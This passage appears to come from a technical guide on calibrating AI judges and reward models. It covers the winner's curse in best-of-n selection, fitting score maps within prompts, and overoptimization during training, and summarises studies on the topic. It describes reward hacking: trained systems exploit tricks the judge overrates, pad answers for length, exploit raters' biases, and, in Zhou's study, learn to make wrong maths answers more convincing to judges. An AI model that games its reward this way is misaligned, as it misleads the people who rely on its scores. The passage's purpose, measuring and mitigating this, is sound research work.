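A single map also fails if the judge scores some kinds of answer more erratically than others, because an erratic score is more likely to be the highest. Arbuzov simulated ten bidders for the same item whose estimates differed only in how noisy they were. The noisiest bidder won 20.5% of the contests and the most precise won 0.85%. Similarly, a judge that scores Python programs reliably but programs in a rare language erratically will pick too many in the rare language. A single map would overestimate the quality of those winners. A separate map for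 each language would move the rare-language scores closer to the average, which could change the winner.

### A best-of-4 test with 5,000 prompts

The condition fails because all the answers to a prompt share its difficulty. For example, two answers to different prompts might each score 80 out of 100, while the first one's rivals score about 80 and the second one's score about 60. The second prompt is probably harder, so judge error is more likely to have inflated its 80. Because the rivals' scores are informative, the two answers need different corrections.

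Landesberg's main experiment shows how large this effect can be. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and four answers to each, from the base, clone, modified-prompt and premium systems described earlier. Over all answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. The correlation fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores.

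The judge was therefore better at recognizing which prompts had good answers than which answer to a prompt was best. Recovery was only 21%, and the judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among four. If scores followed bell curves without ties, a correlation of 0.27 would give a recovery of 27%. Ties probably explain part of the shortfall. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time.

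We can use Landesberg's figures to work out how wrong an ordinary correction would be. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in judge scores and 81% of the variance in reference scores. Differences between answers to the same prompt account for the remaining 26% and 19%. The slope of a fitted line is the correlation times the ratio of standard deviations, so

- slope over all answers = 0.47 × *σ*_H/*σ*_J
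- slope within prompts = 0.27 × (√0.19 *σ*_H)/(√0.26 *σ*_J) = 0.23 × *σ*_H/*σ*_J.

The first slope is about twice the second, so a straight line fitted to pooled data makes differences between answers to the same prompt look about twice as large as they are. A team that used that line to estimate how much best-of-4 had improved its answers would report about double the real gain.

We can convert these slopes to the 100-point scale using other figures from the study. If two prompts' average judge scores differ by 10 points, their average reference scores differ by nearly 10. If the judge scores of two answers to the same prompt differ by 10 points, the expected difference in their reference scores is only 4. The pooled line gives about 8 in both cases, so it slightly understates differences between prompts and greatly overstates the differences between answers that decide the winner.

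The study names GPT-5 as the judge, yet GPT-5's scores reached a recovery of 80% in a pilot with 40 prompts. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) describes a public sample of what appears to be the same data, in which GPT-5 supplied the reference scores and the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. The 21% may therefore describe a weaker judge than GPT-5, and the "best" answer may be the one GPT-5 scored highest. The slope calculation holds whichever model produced the scores.

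### Other judges and easier comparisons

Landesberg found the same gap between overall and within-prompt correlation in all five judges in the 500-prompt test.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
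| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery stays close to the within-prompt correlation, as the bell-curve model predicts. To know whether a judge is good enough for best-of-n, a team should therefore measure that correlation, using several rated answers per prompt. Those answers should be as similar to one another as the ones the judge will choose between. When Landesberg added answers from a deliberately unhelpful system to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four.

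Small but serious faults are especially hard for judges to detect. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of AI research agents, which search for evidence and write long reports. It inserted one error into a copy of each agent's reasoning, tool use or final report, then had the judges score the original and the copy separately. The best judges gave the original a higher score in 46% of cases for reasoning, 55% for tool use and 48% for reports. These figures count ties as failures, so the judges did not necessarily prefer the faulty copy in the remaining cases. But in best-of-n selection, a tie gives the faulty copy the same chance of being chosen as the original.

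### Improving the choice itself

Recalibration doesn't change which answer scores highest, so making a better choice requires new verdicts. One option is to have the judge compare answers directly. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers to the same prompts. Ties fell from 60% with separate scores to 4% with direct comparison, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference ranked one answer higher, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time.

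That improvement may partly reflect a difference between judges. If GPT-4.1-nano produced the separate scores and GPT-5 made the comparisons, the test also compared a weak judge with a strong one. The advantage disappeared in two smaller best-of-4 tests in which a judge compared every pair of candidates. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26% with separate scores to 12% with comparisons on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 80% to 69% on 40 prompts. Comparing all six pairs also used more than twice as much text as scoring the candidates separately. The samples are too small to show that comparison is generally worse, but a team should test comparison with the number of candidates it plans to use.

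Another option is to have the judge score each answer several times and average the scores. When the judge scored each answer once, two or more answers tied for the top score on 99% of 500 prompts. Averaging five scores per answer reduced this to 29%, but the judge picked the right answer only 3 percentage points more often. In most of the ties, the answers evidently differed in ways the judge could not detect reliably.

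A team can also send some prompts to a better judge or an expert. Landesberg found that choosing prompts where the top two scores were close was hardly better than choosing at random. It worked better to ask the original judge for a range around each score and send the prompts with the widest ranges. When a quarter of the prompts could be sent, this method achieved 26% of the possible improvement over random selection. The ranges were too narrow, since the judge's "95%" ranges contained the right value only 74% of the time.

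### Fitting the map to winners

When the condition fails, a team can avoid the problem by building its anchor set from winners. For each anchor prompt, it generates the usual 16 answers, takes the one the judge scores highest, and asks people to rate it. A map from the winners' scores to these ratings is right on average for future winners, provided the system, judge, prompts and number of candidates stay the same. Using winners also places the anchors at the top of the scale, where the team needs them.

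Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, tested a version of this with verifiers, which predict whether a model's worked solution to a maths problem is correct. Balaji set a score threshold intended to keep the error rate among accepted solutions below a target, using solutions that hadn't been picked for their scores. The verifier then chose the solution it scored highest from up to 32 for each new problem. One type of verifier used the model's confidence in its own text, and another, called a probe, used the model's internal activations. The table shows the error rate among accepted solutions divided by the target, so a value above 1 means the error rate exceeded the target.

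| Model and verifier | One solution | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.69 |

For Qwen3-4B, the target was about 10%, but in the worst case roughly 15% of accepted solutions were wrong. These figures come only from the 3% to 14% of trials in which the method found a threshold it could guarantee. In the other trials, it accepted nothing.

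Setting the threshold on best-of-n winners restored the guarantee, but with 32 candidates, three of the four combinations accepted no more than 0.5% of solutions on average. Only the probe on Qwen3.5-4B accepted more than before selection, 22% compared with 9%. The low acceptance comes in large part from requiring a formal guarantee with small calibration sets of 74 and 122 problems. To guarantee an error rate below 10%, the method needs at least 51 accepted solutions with no errors. A team that only wants a fair average score for its winners needs less data.

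A map fitted to winners has to be refitted whenever the number of candidates changes, and again if developers train the system on the judge's scores. It cannot show how much selection helped, because nobody has rated the losers or a random choice. Even a correct map can only show that selection does harm, not prevent it. With the probe on Qwen3-4B, the accuracy of the chosen solution peaked with two candidates and was 3.3 percentage points lower with 32. The uncertainty was large, so the decline may not be real.

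### Fresh data for the final estimate

A team that needs only the winners' average quality can skip the map and have people rate the winners on a random sample of new prompts. If the team also compares these ratings with the corrected scores, it is running the transport test with best-of-n as the new system.

The same precaution applies when a team tries many instructions for a system on a benchmark and reports the best result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues studied this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), using 11 open models and exam questions in mathematics and law. In four sets of experiments, the winner's score on the questions used to choose it was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the study's reference value.

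That range exaggerates the winner's curse, because the reference value is the performance of a nearly equally weighted mixture of all the candidate instructions, not the performance of the winner. For example, if one of two candidates is 5 points more accurate, their weights are 51% and 49%. The real benefit of choosing the better instruction therefore counts as an error. The study's own method, SIREN, came within 0.2 points of the reference on average, but SIREN's weighting rule defines the reference.

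Another of the study's methods gives a better estimate of the winner's curse. It used half of the questions to choose the winner and the other half to score it, then averaged the results over ten random splits. These scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when the same questions were used for both. Even this gap slightly overstates the curse, because choosing on half the questions produces somewhat worse winners.

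Fresh data corrects the average score but doesn't show which individual answers deserve their scores. It also works only once, because if the team looks at the result, tries more instructions and reports the best of those on the same questions, selection will again bias the reported score upward.

### Fitting within prompts

The most direct way to stop differences between prompts from distorting the map is to fit it to differences between answers to the same prompt. Sood proposes

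probability that A is better than B = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*J*_A − *J*_B))).

Anything that raises both scores equally, such as an easy prompt, cancels out. The formula has no intercept, so swapping the two answers turns a probability of 70% into 30%, as it should. A team with enough data can use an isotonic curve with the same symmetry instead.

Sood's data offer little evidence that this works. The fitted value of *β* came from comparing 480 answers to different prompts with one another, so differences between prompts did not cancel out. A smaller test used 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt. The judge scored both answers equally in 47% of the pairs and was right on 22 of the remaining 26, or 85%. But it was right on all 18 pairs that included an answer from a deliberately unhelpful system and on only four of the other eight.

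A map of differences also cannot say whether the winner is good, only how likely it is to be better than another candidate. To estimate its quality, the team can fit a line with two slopes:

corrected score = *a* + *b*₁ × (average judge score for the prompt) + *b*₂ × (answer's score − that average).

The slopes from the best-of-4 study are about 0.97 for *b*₁ and 0.40 for *b*₂. If four candidates score 90, 80, 80 and 70, the line with these slopes places the winner 4 points above the average of the four, compared with 8 points for the pooled line. The highest-scoring candidate still wins because *b*₂ is positive.

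Estimating *b*₂ requires human ratings of at least two answers to each anchor prompt, so 200 ratings cover at most 100 prompts. The answers should come from the system that will produce the candidates, because the slope across systems may not match the slope across one system's attempts. In Landesberg's only test with four attempts by one system, the overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation 0.29, but recovery was 2%. The test had only 24 prompts, so the recovery figure is very uncertain. If it is typical, even a perfectly fitted line would mostly show that the winner is no better than a random attempt.

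## Training a system against a recalibrated judge

Unlike best-of-n selection, which only picks among answers a system already writes, training changes which answers it writes. After enough training on a judge's scores, the system may mostly give kinds of answer that were rare or absent when the team collected its anchor set. The old map can be wrong about these answers, and training pushes the system towards the ones it overrates.

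### The penalty for drifting

Developers usually limit how far a system can move from its starting model. They train it to maximize

average corrected score − *λ* × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the system's answers differ from the starting model's. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the trained system's answers, in units called nats, and it is 0 if nothing has changed. A larger penalty weight *λ* keeps the system closer to its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the best possible result under this penalty. The system gives answer *y* with probability

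*π*(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*) × exp(*g*(*y*)/*λ*),

where *π*₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability and *g*(*y*) the corrected score.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses a trick that earns a corrected score of 5, while all the others get a 3. With *λ* = 0.5, training multiplies the trick's odds by exp(2/0.5) ≈ 55, and it appears in 5% of answers. With *λ* = 0.2, the factor is about 22,000 and the trick appears in 96%. An anchor set of 200 random answers drawn before training would probably contain no examples of it.

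In this ideal case, two answers to the same prompt with the same corrected score keep their relative odds, so an answer to that prompt with a score of 5 is as likely to be a trick as before. The map fails mainly because most answers now score near the top, where it had few anchors. Real training adjusts the model step by step, and a trick that works on every prompt may be easier to learn than getting each answer right. Tricks can then become more common among answers with the same score, which makes the map wrong even where it had plenty of anchors.

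### Flat stretches, ceilings and straight lines

Selection depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on their size. The next table applies the formula to the maps from the eight-answer example, with *λ* = 0.5. It shows how much training multiplies an answer's odds relative to an answer with a judge score of 5. The last row assumes the judge's scores have no upper limit, as with many reward models.

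| Judge score | Isotonic regression | Straight line | Straight line capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | 37 | 37 |
| 12 | 10 | 563 | 86 |

The isotonic map gives judge scores of 5, 6 and 7 the same value, so the system gains nothing by improving an answer from a 5 to a 7. That flat stretch comes from only three human ratings and could be due to chance. Above the highest judge score in the anchor set, the map repeats its top value, so higher scores earn no extra reward.

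A straight-line recalibration keeps raising the reward even at scores that no anchor supports. Its only effect on training is to change the weight of the penalty. If *g*(*j*) = *α* + *βj*, the constant cancels and training multiplies the odds by exp(*βj*/*λ*), the same as training on the raw scores with a penalty weight of *λ*/*β*. A capped line still rewards higher scores in the middle of the scale but limits the reward at the top.

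*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how such shapes affect training. The researchers passed a reward model's scores through different functions and trained Gemma2-2B on the results. The table shows how often another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, adjusted for length.

| Reward | Win rate |
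|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| S-shaped curve | 70.8% |

The best-performing curve is 1/(1 + exp(−(*r* − *r*₀))), where *r* is the answer's score and *r*₀ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. It has the same form as Platt scaling, but its slope is fixed rather than fitted to human verdicts. It is steepest where training begins and levels off later. When the researchers shifted the curve so that it started nearly flat, the system learned slowly and still exploited the reward model later. Clipping probably failed because the limits rose along with the system's scores.

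Part of the benefit depended on the training algorithm. Fu and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which a second network learns to predict rewards, and very large rewards made that network unstable. The curve helped less with GRPO, which has no such network. The table also shows each system after a full pass through the data, when the raw-score system was already worse than an earlier version of itself. Still, the map that best predicts human ratings may not be the best reward. A team that plans to train on its corrected scores could replace the isotonic steps with a smooth, bounded curve and check that the curve predicts ratings nearly as well.

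### Rare but enormous errors

A ceiling also prevents a failure that the drift penalty cannot. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider judge errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. Suppose the chance of an error above *t* points is 1/*t*². A system that gives answers with errors above 100 points 1% of the time raises its average score by at least a point and drifts by only 0.04 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above 10,000 points once in 10,000 times, it still gains at least a point, but the drift is only 0.0008 nats. The average score can rise without limit at almost no penalty, while nearly all the answers stay the same.

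If the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, raising the average error by 1 point requires at least 0.5 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving true quality. They doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

They examined two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for text that one of them, Starling 7B, would greatly overrate. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would add less than 0.03 points to the average score and require about 13 nats. Future reward models may behave differently, but an isotonic map rules out the problem because its output never exceeds the highest human rating in the anchor set. The system can still repeat an error often, because the map limits only the size of each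 error.

### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to quality when a system optimizes an imperfect score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. The team trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then optimized a system for the smaller models' scores. With *d* = √KL, the large model's score changed by

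- *d*(*α* − *βd*) with best-of-n selection
- *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) with reinforcement learning.

The coefficients *α* and *β* differ between the two methods. A larger *α* means faster early gains, and a larger *β* means the gains disappear sooner. With best-of-n, quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the small model's score keeps rising. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and the formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. In reinforcement learning, the drift penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early.

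Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two scores to random error, which is the winner's curse again and which a recalibration map can allow for. They attribute the eventual decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and a map fitted to old answers contains no information about those.

Later work has confirmed the overall pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality.

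Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much the amount of data matters. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* the permitted drift in nats. Drift beyond about ln *M* brings no further benefit. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to a million, doubles the useful drift but raises the largest gain by only about 40%.

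They tested this rule on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, even when about a third of the labels were flipped. For the smallest reward models, a rule based on ln *M* without the square root fitted about equally well. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so the result describes the benefit of adding prompts, not of adding comparisons per prompt. The researchers selected or reweighted 8,192 existing answers per prompt instead of training a system on the scores, and this method cannot produce answers that the starting model would almost never write.

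### Removing the reward for length

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) corrects reward models for length bias without human ratings. Its method estimates the average reward at each answer length and subtracts it, which assumes true quality does not depend on length. Combined with a fixed deduction per character, the method raised the average benchmark score of 33 reward models by 3.1 points.

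The team also tested the corrected rewards in training. For each of about 60,000 prompts, the reward model chose the best and worst of five answers, and the system trained on those pairs. GPT-4 then judged the trained systems' answers, with an allowance for length. Training on the corrected reward instead of the raw one raised the win rate by about 9.5 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and about 7 points for Gemma 2 9B. The fixed deduction alone produced most of the gain. In one test with Llama, the win rate was 41.0% with the raw reward, 48.4% with the fixed deduction and 50.5% with the full method.

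The win-rate measure favours the method because it also removes the effect of length. Scores on eight standard tests are better evidence. Training lowered these scores, but by less with the corrected reward. In one experiment with Gemma, the average score fell from 63.7 to 58.9 with the raw reward and to 60.8 with the corrected one.

The 2024 study of direct training methods was less encouraging. A length correction changed how much quality the system gained at each level of drift, but it did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse. Both results can be right, because removing one bias can help when training is moderate, while longer training leads the system to exploit other biases.

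Rewarding length as much as people do causes a different problem in training, because the system can raise its score by padding its answers. With the earlier correction of 0.2 points per 100 words and *λ* = 0.1, each additional 100 words multiplies an answer's odds by e² ≈ 7.4. A team may therefore need one map for measurement that rewards length and another for training that does not.

### Training on a model's own verdicts

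Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how far a judge's verdicts can move away from the truth. Zhou had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write several answers to each school mathematics problem and judge them without seeing the correct answer, then trained it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou checked its answers to 1,319 new problems against the correct ones and did not use the results in training. The first two rows of the table average three runs after training, and the others come from one run.

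| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the model accepts as judge | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that are right | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers that Qwen3-4B accepts | 65% | 91% |
| Wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B accepts | 48% | 57% |
| Wrong answers that Gemma 3 12B accepts | 76% | 92% |
| Wrong answers that Qwen3-14B accepts | 57% | 77% |
| Wrong answers that the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all accept | 44% | 55% |

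The wrong answers became more convincing to judges not used in training. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge approved, the judge's scores did not become inflated and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points.

The gap between approval and accuracy is so large partly because Zhou kept the model from reasoning at length before answering, which left most of its answers wrong. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was only 9 to 13 points when the models could reason and were right 76% to 88% of the time. When Gemma 3 12B was both the system and the judge, training inflated approval in three of five runs.

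Before training, 28% of the answers the judge accepted were right, compared with 3% of those it rejected. A recalibration map that replaced each verdict with the matching rate would put accuracy after training at about 26%, much closer to the true 20% than the judge's 94%. But it would also report a gain of 5 percentage points that did not happen, because the share of accepted answers that were right had fallen to 21%. Refitting the map after training would correct the average but not restore the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The judge now accepted right answers only 6 points more often than wrong ones, down from 31 points before training.

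Changing how the judge worked was more effective. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to solve the problem again and reject doubtful answers, but it accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. Zhou then trained the model on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs.

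This works because the judge could solve 93% of the problems when free to reason, so it had in effect produced an answer key. The method needs a judge that can do the task and answers it can compare exactly. On programming problems, committing to a solution first helped larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of its solutions were wrong.

### Refitting in rounds

To keep its calibration map current, a team can train the system a limited distance, have people rate a sample of the current version's answers, refit the map to those ratings, and repeat the cycle with the new scores. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that reward models become less reliable at high scores because they learned from the starting model's weaker answers. The new ratings add data on the stronger answers that were missing.

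Gao and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of the benefit. If each of *k* rounds covers a distance of *d*/*k*, and *α* and *β* stay the same, the total gain is

*k* × (*d*/*k*)(*α* − *β* ln(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d* + *β* ln *k*).

With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, for example, one round gains at most 5, at *d* = 20. Four rounds over the same total distance gain 12, and could gain 20 by continuing to *d* = 80. The formula implies that the largest possible gain is proportional to the number of rounds, but this proportionality cannot hold indefinitely.

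In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds and found that improvement slowed after about three. A large reward model again took the place of people, supplying preferences on 1,000 prompts per round. In the first round, quality fell below its starting level once drift passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, quality stayed above that level even at high drift, although some over-optimization remained.

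Training the reward model on the ratings from all rounds worked best. Part of this advantage came from having four times as much data by the end. But training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round, so rating the current system's answers helped even without the extra data.

Restarting each round from the original model was also safest. Systems that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimized. Restarting discards the system's training from earlier rounds but keeps the reward model's.

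These experiments retrained the reward model, which can learn to recognize a new trick. Refitting a recalibration map does less, because the map gives the same value to every answer with the same judge score. Suppose 90% of the answers with a judge score of 5 are good and deserve a 4.5, while the other 10% use a trick and deserve a 2. The map gives them all 4.25. If training raises the share of tricks to 60%, the refitted map gives them all 3.0, so good answers lose as much reward as tricks do. If answers with a judge score of 4 deserve a 3.5, isotonic regression merges the two score groups, because it can't give a higher score a lower value. The system then has no reason to prefer one group over the other. To separate the tricks from the good answers, the team needs a feature that identifies the tricks, or a better judge.

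Pooling ratings from all rounds also works better for a reward model than for a recalibration map. A reward model can learn that old and new answers with the same judge's score differ in quality, but a map that uses only the score averages them. Fitting such a map therefore requires giving recent ratings extra weight, as the Canadian weather service's method does.

The team has to pay for new ratings each round, and training has to wait for the raters. With 200 ratings to refit the map and another 100 for the transport test from *Causal Judge Evaluation*, four rounds take 1,200 ratings. If the test passes, the team can skip that round's refit and keep the old map.

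Even perfect refitting removes only the judge's errors that the raters don't share. In an earlier example, the judge overrated long answers by 0.8 points and the raters by 0.5. Suppose long and short answers are equally good, 5% of the starting model's answers are long, and *λ* = 0.2. Training on the judge's raw scores raises the share of long answers to 74%. Training with a map that uses length and matches the raters exactly still raises it to 39%. If the team starts the next round from that system and penalizes drift only from there, the share reaches 89%. Refitting cannot stop this because the scores already match the ratings. The system is now exploiting the raters' bias and may learn other ways to persuade them.

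The experiments by Gao and Wolf could not reveal this problem because the same large reward model both supplied the ratings and defined true quality. Gao and colleagues identify the difference between labels and what people want as a separate source of over-optimization, which they did not study.

### Lucky scores in self-improvement loops

Scores can also mislead when the evaluator makes no mistakes. In Hu and Tang's *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), models rewrote their own instructions. In each generation, the model proposed four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying bank customers' requests, and solving school mathematics problems. All had known correct answers, so there was no AI judge to exploit.

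With 16 questions, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In the bank task with 16 questions, the loop's score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which could be chance. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, and reusing the same few questions gave harmful proposals many chances to appear to be improvements.

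Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not produce better systems overall. Using more questions always brought the reported score closer to the true score, but it raised final accuracy only on question classification, not on mathematics. GEPA, an established program for improving prompts, also overstated its gains. With 16 validation questions, it reported a gain of 38.8 points on question classification, when the real gain was 19.2.

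Hu and Tang removed most of the error by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. The average bias disappeared, and the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. This extra test added about a tenth to the number of evaluations. An error of 5.7 points is still too large to confirm small gains; that would take a few hundred questions.

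### Keeping one evaluator out of training

New questions were enough for Hu and Tang because their scoring was correct. Zhou's judge accepted 94% of the answers to problems that the model had never trained on, so new questions alone would not have exposed the failure, and only the check against correct answers did.

Holding out a second AI judge may not help either. Zhou also trained the model to satisfy judges from three model families at once. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no role in that training, accepted 56% of wrong answers before and 85% after. A held-out evaluator therefore needs information that the training judges lack, such as correct answers, program tests or later outcomes. If crowdworkers supply the reference judgments, experts with more time could serve as the held-out evaluator. Other crowdworkers would probably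 share the biases that the system has learned to exploit.

A team that reserves its experts for testing gives up some of the benefit of using their verdicts as a reward, since Zhou's model did improve when it trained on correct answers. But measurement needs far fewer judgments than training. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A few hundred expert verdicts would therefore add little to such training, yet 100 can be enough for an audit like the one described earlier. A team that only needs to fit a map has less reason to hold verdicts back, because a few hundred ratings can improve the map considerably.

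An evaluator can also influence training without supplying rewards. If a team uses the held-out score to choose the penalty weight, decide when to stop or pick among saved versions, it is selecting for that score, and the winner's curse applies. The team can instead divide its held-out items into batches and use each batch for one decision. With 300 items, it can run three checks of 100, and it should save the last batch until it has chosen the version it plans to release.
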